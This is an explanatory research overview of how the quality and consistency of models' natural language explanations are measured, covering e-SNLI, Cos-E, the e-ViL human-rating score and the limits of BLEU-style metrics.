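# Measuring the quality of natural language explanations, and whether quality predicts consistency

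## What are natural language explanations, and what does it mean for them to be good or consistent?

A natural language explanation is a short free-text reason that a model gives for its answer, usually a sentence or two. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes it as a human-like argument in support of a prediction. An older alternative is to highlight the input words that most influenced the model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that free text can also include information from outside the input, such as common knowledge. Natural language explanations differ from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, which researchers introduced mainly to improve the answers.

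Early systems had to learn to explain from datasets of human explanations, but large language models now explain on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that these explanations are highly plausible, meaning that they convince readers, but questionably faithful, meaning that it is unclear how well they describe what the model did. Researchers have mostly assessed explanations by how convincing they are, and less often by whether a single model's explanations contradict each other. Testing whether a model with better-rated explanations also contradicts itself less requires separate definitions of a good explanation and a consistent one, and tasks on which to apply them.

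### Two tasks with human explanations

Much of the early evidence comes from two text datasets, e-SNLI and Cos-E.

e-SNLI builds on natural language inference, a task in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to name the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if neither holds. In one example from the dataset the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the human explanation reads: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

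The roughly 570,000 sentence pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The premises are from image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, and wrote an explanation using at least half of the highlighted words. The highlighting rules depended on the label. For example, workers had to highlight a word in both sentences of a contradiction, but for a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Browser checks blocked very short explanations and copies of either sentence. The team collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair, from 6,325 workers in all. They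 also searched for empty templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and replaced the 11% of explanations that fitted one.

Cos-E (Common Sense Explanations) does something similar for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. For the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The right answer is "have fun", and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, also used Mechanical Turk and had workers highlight words before writing, but they collected only one explanation per question, even for validation. They required at least four words and filtered out stock sentences saying that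 the answer was the only correct option. Version 1.0 has three choices per question and covers 7,610 training and 950 validation questions. Version 1.11 has five choices per question and covers 9,741 training and 1,221 validation questions. Many Cos-E explanations were still noisy after these checks, which is a problem when a metric uses them as the standard.

In both datasets, the workers already knew the right answer, so their explanations are justifications of a given label. A model that learns to imitate these explanations is therefore learning to write justifications.

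### Answer first or explanation first

Below, *x* is the input, *y* is the answer and *z* is the explanation. An answer-first system draws the answer from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then the explanation from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). An explanation-first system draws the explanation from *p*(*z* | *x*) and then the answer from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), or, in the strictest version, from *p*(*y* | *z*), using only the explanation. Sun also lists a joint arrangement, in which a single model produces the answer and explanation together from *p*(*y*, *z* | *x*).

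Camburu and colleagues tried both orders on e-SNLI. Their answer-first model reached 83.96% label accuracy, and their best explanation-first model reached 81.71%. The team also graded explanations by hand for the first 100 test pairs, counting only those where the model's label was right. They judged 34.68% of the answer-first model's explanations correct, compared with 64.27% for the explanation-first model. The order does not account for the whole gap, because the team selected the answer-first model purely for its label accuracy, and the explanation-first model also had an attention mechanism. Without attention, 49.8% of the explanation-first model's explanations were correct.

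Explanation-first systems look more trustworthy because the answer depends on the explanation, but it may not depend on the reason the explanation gives. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, doubt that this design helps much. They argue that a model must first work out the correct label before it can write an explanation of it. Human explanations in e-SNLI also have a typical wording for each label, such as "X implies Y" for entailment, so the second step need only recognise the wording. The e-SNLI experiments partly support their argument, since a classifier that received only the explanation recovered the right label 96.83% of the time.

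Three models from 2019 and 2020 recur in the studies of contradiction.

- **NILE**, Kumar and Talukdar's own model for natural language inference, uses three copies of the language model GPT-2, one per label, to write a candidate explanation in favour of each label. A classifier then scores the candidates alongside the premise and hypothesis, and the label with the highest score becomes the answer.
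- **CAGE**, by Rajani and colleagues, is an explanation-first system for CommonsenseQA: the language model GPT writes an explanation from the question and choices, and the classifier BERT reads it and picks an answer. The explanations raised validation accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%.
- **WT5**, by Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, is a single text-to-text model that writes the label, then the word "explanation:", then a reason. The team trained it on both datasets, in sizes of about 220 million and 11 billion parameters.

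### Quality and faithfulness

The *quality* of an explanation is how well it justifies the answer, as judged by people or by a score meant to approximate their judgement. Many papers call this plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to humans. The e-ViL score, which is based on human ratings, measures quality in this sense. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation describes the process that produced the answer.

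*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) reports an output of WT5 that shows how an explanation can be good without being consistent. The premise was "A man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert" and the hypothesis was "A man is on a motorbike". WT5 answered "entailment" and gave the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike." A rater would be unlikely to object, because the statement is true and relevant, and it connects the premise to the hypothesis.

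The explanation may still not be faithful. WT5 may have used the fact about dirt bikes to choose its label, or it may have relied on some surface pattern and then produced the kind of sentence that e-SNLI workers tend to write. SNLI has many such patterns. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that never received the premise still got 67% of the labels right. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that WT5 could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

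Asking more raters would not help us judge faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) provides a small example. It describes training language models so that what drives the explanation matches what drives the answer. Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale, and the average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the retrained ones. Both averages are near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear and illustrates the difficulty of using plausibility to detect one.

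Quality also depends on who is judging. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a lay reader even though a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. Faithfulness doesn't vary with the reader, but it is much harder to measure. Sun notes that there is still no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy, and some may measure only whether the model's outputs agree with one another. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not.

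### Three kinds of consistency

Papers use "consistency" to mean different things. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), it means that a model gives consistent explanations on similar examples. Other papers use it to mean that an explanation fits the answer it accompanies. It helps to separate three properties.

*Consistency with the answer* means that the explanation supports the answer it accompanies and not a different one. "A dirt bike is a motorbike" is consistent with the answer "entailment". If WT5 had answered "contradiction" and given the same explanation, the explanation would still have been true, but inconsistent with the answer. Readers cannot always judge consistency from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues observe that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why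 the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park".

*Consistency between explanations* means that explanations for different questions about the same context do not contradict each other. In natural language inference, the context is the premise. Jang and colleagues kept the dirt-bike premise and changed the hypothesis to "The man is riding a motorbike", which hardly differs from the original. WT5 now answered "contradiction" and gave the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." The first explanation does well on quality and fits its answer, but it fails this test because the second contradicts it. The second explanation is false, and a rater would presumably mark it down, but it also fits its answer, because "contradiction" would be a reasonable label if a dirt bike were not a motorbike. Checking each explanation only against its own answer would therefore have found no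 problem with either.

*Consistency with behaviour* means that the model answers other inputs as its explanation would lead a reader to expect. Someone who read "A dirt bike is a motorbike" would predict "entailment" for the second hypothesis, so WT5 fails here too. A model can fail in this way even when its explanations don't contradict each other. Suppose WT5 had still answered "contradiction" the second time, but explained that a man in the air cannot be riding anything. The two explanations would no longer disagree about dirt bikes, but the answer would still differ from the reader's prediction. A closely related idea is simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answer from its explanation.

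### What a contradiction implies

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, were the first to search systematically for contradictions of this kind, and they explained what finding one would mean. In their example, a model answers two questions about the same image. Asked "Is there an animal in the image?", it answers yes, "Because there is a dog in the image." Asked "Can you see a Husky in the image?", it answers no, "Because there is no dog in the image."

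When a model's explanations contradict each other, its decision process was faulty, an explanation was unfaithful, or both. Suppose the model explains one answer by the presence of a dog in an image and another by the dog's absence. If both explanations are faithful, the model relied on a false belief about the image for one of the answers, so at least one answer came from a faulty decision process. If the decision process was sound both times, at least one explanation misdescribes it.

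The text alone does not show where the fault lies. Suppose the image contains a Labrador. The model might detect the dog while processing the first question but miss it while processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful even though they contradict each other, as Camburu and colleagues stress, and the fault would lie in the model's vision. Or the model might detect the dog both times, correctly rule out a Husky because of the breed, and then generate a bad reason for that decision. It might even have learned to answer "no" whenever a question names a breed, and make up the reason as well, so that both its decision process and its explanation are faulty. The text is word for word the same in all three cases, and both answers are correct each time, so checking accuracy would not distinguish the cases either.

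The difference matters considerably to anyone relying on the model. Jang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stops and tells its passenger that the light is red, but says the light is green when the passenger rephrases the question. If the light was green, the car should not have stopped, and its perception or control needs repair. If the light was red, the car was right to stop but its second explanation was wrong, so the repair should be to whatever generates its explanations.

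Finding out which fault is present requires evidence beyond the text. One could mask the dog in the image and see whether the answer to the first question changes. But Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models often keep giving the same answer from stored knowledge after the relevant part of the input is removed, and that unnatural inputs can cause odd behaviour. They also note that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on an identical input. A contradiction may therefore come from random variation between runs, which makes it harder to reproduce, but at least one of the runs still involved a bad decision or a bad explanation of it.

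Consistency does not imply faithfulness either. A model that answered from surface patterns and gave the same invented reason every time would never contradict itself, but its explanations would still be unfaithful.

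## How is the e-ViL score calculated?

The e-ViL score is an average of human ratings. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for vision-language tasks, in which a model receives an image with some text, such as a question, and has to give an answer and explain it. Several groups had already built models that did this, but their results were not comparable because they used different datasets and ran their human evaluations differently. They asked annotators different questions, some collected absolute ratings while others collected rankings, and they used different formulas for the final score.

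Automatically comparing each explanation with a human-written one would not have solved the problem, because two good explanations can share hardly any words. If the question is whether a girl in a photograph is happy, one good explanation for answering yes might point to her smile and another to the goal her team has just scored. Kayser and colleagues confirmed that automatic metrics correlate only weakly with human ratings, and they based the benchmark on human evaluation.

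### The three datasets

VQA-X has about 33,000 question-answer pairs about photographs, with human explanations. Many of the explanations are easy to guess without the image. For example, if the question is what a woman is doing and the answer is "surfing", a model can write "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard".

VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning) is harder. Its questions are about film stills and often concern what people feel or intend. In the original task, a model picked its explanation from four options, but Kayser and colleagues had models write their own.

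The team made the third dataset, e-SNLI-VE, from e-SNLI. SNLI's premises are image captions, so they could replace each caption with its photograph and keep the hypothesis, label and explanation. But a photograph shows details that its caption omits, which can make a neutral label wrong. For example, the caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether the couple are inside a church, so the original label was neutral, but the photograph shows an outdoor wedding. In a sample of 535 pairs, 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. Crowd workers therefore relabelled the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets and changed 39% of them. For the training set, the team used automatic filters to remove doubtful labels and poor explanations. This left more than 430,000 examples, but the team still judged about a quarter of the training explanations bad. Some pairs are also ambiguous.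 When three of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs, all three agreed on only 54.

### From one rating to an overall score

Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk first solve the task themselves by choosing one of three possible answers. This makes them think about the question and lets the researchers discard the ratings of anyone who answers wrongly. The annotators then read two explanations of the correct answer, one from the model and one from the dataset, without knowing which is which. For each explanation, they answer "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" The options are "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no", worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The instructions tell annotators to ignore small grammatical errors and not to accept a mere restatement as an explanation.

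For each model and dataset, the team drew 300 items that the model had answered correctly, each with a different image, and assigned three annotators to each item. Annotators rated one model at a time so that one model's bad explanations would not make another's look better. They saw a human explanation beside every generated one, which gave them the same point of reference for each model.

The benchmark has three scores:

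- **S_T**, the task score, is usually the share of questions that the model answers correctly.
- **S_E**, the explanation score, is the average rating of the explanations whose answers were correct. The researchers average the ratings for each item first, then average across items.
- **S_O**, the overall score, is S_T × S_E.

If three annotators answer "yes", "weak yes" and "no", the item scores (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56. The score for a whole dataset is calculated the same way. For the human explanations in VQA-X, 66.3% of responses were "yes", 25.1% "weak yes", 4.5% "weak no" and 4.1% "no". The score out of 100 is 66.3 + (25.1 × 2/3) + (4.5 × 1/3) + 0 = 84.5.

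The overall score is the task score multiplied by the explanation score. On VQA-X, e-UG, the team's own model, had a task score of 80.5% and an explanation score of 71.5%, so its overall score was 0.805 × 0.715, or 57.6%. Averaging explanation scores over all its answers, with zero for every explanation of a wrong answer, would give the same result, though only approximately on VQA-X, where a question can have several acceptable answers that earn partial credit. The multiplication prevents a model from reaching the top by explaining a few easy answers well and neglecting the task.

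### The 2021 results

Kayser and colleagues compared four models. PJ-X and FME generate explanations with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. RVT and e-UG use the language model GPT-2. RVT gives GPT-2 only a list of objects detected in the image, while e-UG gives it a joint representation of the image and text, produced by a model called UNITER. Each cell below shows S_T / S_E / S_O, in percent.

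| | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | Mean S_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 76.4 / 65.4 / 49.9 | 69.2 / 59.6 / 41.2 | 39.0 / 52.7 / 20.6 | 59.2 |
| FME | 75.5 / 63.2 / 47.7 | 73.7 / 58.5 / 43.1 | 48.9 / 58.5 / 28.6 | 60.1 |
| RVT | 68.6 / 67.1 / 46.0 | 72.0 / 59.4 / 42.8 | 59.0 / 61.8 / 36.4 | 62.8 |
| e-UG | 80.5 / 71.5 / 57.6 | 79.5 / 68.9 / 54.8 | 69.8 / 65.1 / 45.5 | 68.5 |
| Reference explanations | – / 84.5 / – | – / 76.2 / – | – / 77.3 / – | 79.3 |

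These figures are now mainly of historical interest. e-UG scored highest on every dataset, but its mean explanation score was still 10.8 points below that of the reference explanations. The choice between S_E and S_O can change a ranking. On VQA-X, annotators preferred RVT's explanations to PJ-X's, but RVT had a lower S_O because it answered fewer questions correctly.

Small differences in the table may reflect only sampling error, which could move an explanation score based on 300 items by up to six points either way. The three older models are therefore indistinguishable on e-SNLI-VE. In the team's statistical tests across all datasets, e-UG scored clearly higher than the other models, and RVT scored higher than PJ-X.

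Annotators could also tick three shortcomings. An explanation might not sufficiently justify the answer, as when a model explains "the sea is not calm" with "because it's cloudy". It might also misdescribe the image or be nonsense, such as "a man cannot be a man". Annotators marked 15.9% of e-UG's explanations as misdescribing the image, compared with 20.4% to 25.0% for the other models. They marked 25.0% of e-UG's explanations as insufficient justification, which is within the other models' range of 23.1% to 26.4%. e-UG's lead therefore seems to come mostly from describing images more accurately.

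RVT's second place suggests that the ratings may not measure how much an explanation relies on the image. Kayser and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write explanations from the question and answer, without the image, and it did nearly as well as RVT on most automatic metrics. They concluded that RVT had learned its explanations mostly from spurious correlations. Annotators still gave RVT an average of 62.8, higher than two models with fuller access to the image.

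### Do later scores mean the same thing?

In *NLX-GPT*, Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) used the same rating procedure on a model that writes its answer and explanation as one piece of text. The model scored 83.2 on VQA-X and 67.4 on e-SNLI-VE. In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) used at least five annotators per item to rate their model, OFA-X. OFA-X scored 89.5 on VQA-X and 85.7 on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 89.9 and 85.0 for the reference explanations. By this measure, models had matched human explanations on two of the three datasets within about a year.

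But the reference explanations' scores had also risen by 5 to 10 points since 2021, although the explanations came from the same datasets. The annotators and some of the rules were different. For example, Kayser and colleagues let workers submit a batch only if they had answered at least 80% of the task questions correctly, whereas Plüster and colleagues let them submit regardless and discarded the ratings that came with wrong answers.

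This shift affects comparisons between models. On VCR, the newer model, OFA-X, scored 68.9 and e-UG scored 65.1, but OFA-X did worse relative to the human reference explanations. It was 18.7 points below them, whereas e-UG had been 12.2 points below.

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) collected new ratings for the four original models while testing its own model, RExC. On VCR, the four models' scores ranged from 52.7 to 65.1 in the original study, but only from 73.0 to 75.1 with the new ratings. FME had been 5.8 points ahead of PJ-X and was now 0.9 behind. An e-ViL score is therefore best compared with other scores from the same study and the same pool of annotators.

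Work on the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 often uses other measures. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) measures how well Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 predict the labels in e-SNLI-VE, and how often each model keeps its answer when it has to write the explanation first. It does not collect ratings. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) scores explanations from models such as GPT-4o on visual fidelity (how well they match the image) and contrastiveness (how well they pick out details that favour the answer over its alternatives).

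Researchers still collect human ratings, and some are more detailed than e-ViL's. *VisExMEM* (2026) had annotators judge explanations of why an image and a caption do or do not match, including some from GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for correctness, visual grounding, clarity and usefulness. A single e-ViL rating combines all of these, so a low score could mean that an explanation misdescribes the image or that it is hard to follow. OFA-X already matched the reference explanations' scores on two datasets in 2022, so the single question probably also leaves little room to distinguish between today's models.

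### From images to text

The rating question also works for text-only datasets. For e-SNLI, annotators read the premise instead of looking at a photograph. Majumder and colleagues first used it this way on e-SNLI, Cos-E and a third text dataset. Two annotators rated 250 explanations of correct answers for each model and dataset.

To rate the models in which they searched for contradictions, Jang and colleagues took 200 explanations per model and assigned three annotators to each. When they used the e-ViL procedure unchanged, many workers ticked "yes" most of the time.

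The carelessness was visible in Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Jang and colleagues initially got 0.35 on e-SNLI and only 0.06 on Cos-E. Kappa can be near zero even when workers usually give the same answer. Suppose two workers don't read the explanations and each tick "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. They will agree on about 82% of items, but this is the rate expected by chance, so kappa will be about zero.

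Automatic "yes" answers also raise every score and push the scores closer together. If a quarter of all ratings were automatic, two models that would otherwise score 0.40 and 0.60 would receive 0.55 and 0.70.

To catch careless workers, Jang and colleagues hid two items with clear answers in each batch of ten, one "yes" and one "no". They rejected any batch in which the worker got either wrong, and repeated the process until they were rejecting fewer than 15% of batches. Kappa rose to 0.46 on e-SNLI and 0.34 on Cos-E. That is a large improvement, especially on Cos-E, but the annotators still often disagreed about what counts as a good explanation of a commonsense answer.

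Majumder and colleagues had reported much higher agreement, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.79 on the same two datasets. They used Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, and a later release of Cos-E, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The scores also differ. Majumder and colleagues' annotators gave WT5 73.0 on Cos-E, while Jang and colleagues' annotators gave it 0.55, and the two studies rank NILE and WT5 in opposite orders on e-SNLI.

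The "e-ViL score" in Jang and colleagues' results is the average rating, not S_O. They do not state whether they sampled only correct answers, as the original protocol requires. This matters little on e-SNLI, where the models were right about 91% of the time. But on Cos-E, WT5 was right only 65.1% of the time, so a random sample of 200 would include about 70 explanations of wrong answers. If annotators rated those lower, the reported figure is between S_E and S_O.

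### Testing the design choices

**Explanations of wrong answers count as zero.** Kayser and colleagues describe this as a simplifying assumption, but it can hide large differences in explanation quality. On VQA-X, e-UG answered about 19.5% of questions wrongly, and nobody rated those explanations. If they all deserved zero, e-UG's average explanation score over all answers would be 57.6, and if they all deserved full marks, it would be 77.1. Full marks are unrealistic, but some explanations of wrong answers are useful. If a model answers that there is no animal in a photograph "because there is no dog", when a dog is visible, a developer can tell from the explanation where to look for the fault.

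Sometimes an answer marked wrong is not really wrong. In an example from *Believing without Seeing*, GPT-4o answered the question "What does the screen say?" with "set up windows". The accepted answers were variants of "windows 7 home premium", so it got no credit, even though its explanation quoted that phrase from the screen. The ambiguous labels in e-SNLI-VE create the same problem. They also affect which ratings count, because the evaluation discards the rating of anyone who disagrees with the dataset's label. The remaining raters of an ambiguous item have already accepted the answer, so they are probably more open to an explanation of it.

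The restriction to correct answers matters even more when comparing scores with contradictions. When WT5 contradicted itself about the dirt bike, its second explanation, "A dirt bike is not a motorbike", accompanied a wrong label, and S_E leaves out such explanations. A model could therefore have a high S_E while many of its contradictions involve explanations that nobody rated. A wrong answer in a contradiction does lower S_O, but no more than any other wrong answer. S_O also rises with accuracy, so if models with a higher S_O contradicted themselves less, that might be entirely because they answered better.

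**Each model is scored on a different set of questions**, because the sample includes only questions that the model answered correctly. Kayser and colleagues shuffled each test set once and took each model's first 300 correct answers, which kept the overlap between samples as large as possible. They considered using only the questions that every model had answered correctly, but this would have favoured questions that the weakest model could handle, and the set would have changed whenever someone added a model.

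A bias in favour of weak models may remain. PJ-X answered only 39.0% of VCR questions correctly, compared with 69.8% for e-UG. If PJ-X's correct answers were mostly to easy questions, and easy questions are easier to explain, its explanation score is too high and the true gap between the models is wider than in the table.

Each annotator rated a reference explanation alongside every generated one, which allows a partial check. An alternative score gives a generated explanation 1 if the annotator rated it at least as highly as the reference, and 0 otherwise. This adjusts for strict and lenient annotators, and to some extent for hard items. e-UG still came first on every dataset. However, the score depends on the quality of the reference explanations, which are often poor in e-SNLI-VE.

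**Averaging hides disagreement.** An item rated "yes", "weak yes" and "no" scores 0.56, the same as one rated "weak yes", "weak yes" and "weak no", where the annotators nearly agree. The average also treats the four options as evenly spaced, so moving from "no" to "weak no" raises the score as much as moving from "weak yes" to "yes", though annotators may not see those steps as equal.

Kayser and colleagues also tried using the median response, which doesn't require converting responses to numbers. The first two items would then count as "weak yes" and the third as "weak no". The ranking of the models stayed much the same, with e-UG significantly ahead, so averaging did not create its lead. But the median does not show disagreement either. An item on which the annotators nearly agree and another on which one of them flatly rejects the explanation both count as "weak yes".

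## Can automatic scores stand in for human ratings?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. For *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) paid trained students $450 to rate 300 explanations, which took 30 hours. GPT-3.5 rated the same explanations in two hours for $2. Developers who want to compare dozens of versions of a model can rarely afford human ratings for each one. Even *e-ViL*, which relies on human ratings for its benchmark, used automatic metrics to choose the training settings for its models.

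Most of the older metrics compare an explanation with a human-written reference. More recently, researchers have asked language models to judge explanations directly.

### Comparing an explanation with a reference

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how much of the explanation's wording also occurs in the reference. Suppose the reference is "a dog is an animal" and a model writes "a dog is not an animal". Five of the model's six words are in the reference, and so are three of its five word pairs ("a dog", "dog is" and "an animal"). BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares, so the score for single words and pairs is

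√(5/6 × 3/5) ≈ 0.71

This is a high score for a sentence that directly contradicts the reference. BLEU also penalises explanations shorter than the reference, but this one is longer.

Standard BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words and pools the counts over a whole test set, because a single sentence often has no four-word match. The dog sentence has none, so it would score zero by itself. The zero is unrelated to the negation. "A dog is also an animal" would get the same BLEU score, whatever the maximum sequence length, because the reference contains neither "also" nor "not".

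The other common metrics work differently:

- **ROUGE** also measures how much of the reference the explanation covers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.
- **METEOR** pairs up the words of the two texts and accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. It gives most weight to covering the reference, and subtracts a penalty if the matching words are scattered.
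- **BERTScore** doesn't need matching words. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. The metric then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

METEOR, ROUGE and BERTScore all have trouble with the dog sentence. It contains every word of the reference, so METEOR and ROUGE count them all as matches. BERTScore can reflect some of the effect of "not" on the surrounding words, but five of the six words still closely match a word in the reference.

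A good explanation can score low because its wording differs from the reference. In the *e-ViL* example of the happy girl, one valid explanation is "Because she has a big smile on her face" and another is "Because her team just scored a goal". They share only the words "because", "her" and "a", and no pair of consecutive words. The table shows the scores when the first is the reference and a model writes the second. The ROUGE scores combine precision and recall, and the METEOR scores use the original METEOR formula.

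| | "a dog is not an animal" (contradicts its reference) | "Because her team just scored a goal" (valid alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words and pairs | 0.71 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Several references help with the second problem, since a valid explanation is then more likely to resemble one of them. e-SNLI has three for each test pair, but Cos-E has one per question. More references don't help with negation, which is a serious weakness for a study of contradictions, since contradictory explanations often differ from each other by a single word. If the reference is "A dirt bike is a motorbike", WT5's contradictory explanation, "A dirt bike is not a motorbike", scores 0.76 on the same version of BLEU.

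### Agreement with human ratings

*e-ViL* tested how closely automatic metrics follow human ratings. It excluded 34 of the 3,600 rated explanations because all three annotators had answered the task question wrongly, leaving 3,566. For each metric, it calculated the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 if the metric and the raters rank the explanations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

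| | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

BERTScore had the highest overall correlation with human ratings, at 0.293, so its ranking accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the human ranking. All four metrics did best on VQA-X, where the explanations are simplest. On VCR, the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE-L were too close to zero to be statistically significant. The team suggests that VCR explanations are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same answer. Poor references can't be the main reason, because the metrics did worse on VCR than on e-SNLI-VE even though annotators answered "no" or "weak no" less often when rating VCR's reference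 explanations (12.1% of ratings, compared with 17.2%).

The correlations probably understate somewhat how well the metrics track human ratings. Annotators often disagree, so even a perfect metric could not reach a correlation of 1. The study also covered only explanations of correct answers, which narrows the range of quality that a metric has to detect.

A metric that does badly on individual explanations might still be good enough to compare models, because some of its errors average out over a test set. Jang and colleagues reported both kinds of score for the models in which they searched for contradictions:

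| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI: NILE | 22.3 | 36.3 | 30.2 | 90.0 | 0.80 |
| e-SNLI: WT5-base | 28.4 | 40.6 | 33.7 | 89.8 | 0.76 |
| Cos-E: CAGE | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 85.1 | 0.43 |
| Cos-E: WT5-base | 7.3 | 21.6 | 20.2 | 86.3 | 0.55 |

On Cos-E, where the gap in human ratings is large, every metric agrees with the raters. On e-SNLI, the raters slightly preferred NILE, but BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are all higher for WT5-base. BERTScore is higher for NILE, but only by 0.2 points.

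The reversal on e-SNLI is weaker evidence against BLEU than it looks. The human ratings differ by only 0.04, based on 200 explanations per model, and the raters in Majumder and colleagues' study preferred WT5 to NILE, so the models' true order is uncertain. Still, a model can lead by six BLEU points without clearly leading in human ratings. BLEU also varies between training runs. Narang and colleagues reported 32.4 for WT5-base on e-SNLI, four points more than Jang and colleagues got when they trained it themselves.

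BLEU nevertheless influenced which models Jang and colleagues tested. They left out the 11-billion-parameter version of WT5 because it needed much more computing power and seemed to offer little gain in quality. Its reported BLEU score was 33.7, compared with 32.4 for WT5-base. Human raters might have seen a larger difference between the two models.

### Flawed references

Text-similarity metrics treat the reference as the right answer. If the reference is bad, they penalize good explanations for differing from it and reward bad explanations for sharing its faults.

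Cos-E has many bad references. In version 1.11, the reference for the question "What is the result of applying for job?" is the garbled "being employed applying for job". A model that produced this would get a perfect score. GPT-3 wrote "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome", which would score much lower. Other faults recur across the dataset. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 examples from Cos-E, and it reproduced a stock phrase from the dataset, "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling.

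Jang and colleagues used version 1.0 of Cos-E, while Wiegreffe and colleagues used version 1.11, which has more answer choices. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable, and one version may be noisier than the other.

In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues released a replacement called ECQA, with new explanations for the same CommonsenseQA questions. Annotators had to explain why the right answer was right and why each of the others was wrong.

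Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the quality of the references in all three datasets by having people compare them with explanations from GPT-3. They took 250 items from each dataset and gave GPT-3 the correct answers, so it only had to explain them. Three annotators per item chose the better explanation or called a tie. In the first round, GPT-3's prompt contained example explanations from the dataset, and in the second it contained examples the researchers had carefully written. Each cell shows the percentage of choices for the dataset's explanation, a tie, and GPT-3's explanation.

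| | Examples from the dataset | Examples by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cos-E | 20.3 / 34.9 / 44.8 | 7.2 / 13.9 / 78.9 |
| ECQA | 52.7 / 12.9 / 34.4 | 44.5 / 9.7 / 45.7 |
| e-SNLI | 63.6 / 11.6 / 24.8 | 49.6 / 9.7 / 40.7 |

With the better examples, annotators preferred GPT-3's explanation to the Cos-E reference 78.9% of the time. A similarity metric would have lowered GPT-3's score for each departure from those references. Annotators preferred ECQA's references about as often as GPT-3's explanations, and e-SNLI's references somewhat more often. Language models have improved since 2021, so newer ones would probably do better against all three datasets. Agreement among the annotators was low to moderate, so many individual choices were debatable.

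These preferences do not show that the explanations were sound. In a separate part of the study, annotators judged whether each explanation was acceptable overall and rated specific qualities. Acceptability correlated most strongly with grammar (0.31), and less strongly with supporting the label (0.22), factual accuracy (0.17) and offering new information (0.05). The correlation with accuracy may be low partly because most of the explanations were accurate. Still, human ratings evidently depend on the quality of an explanation's writing as well as its content.

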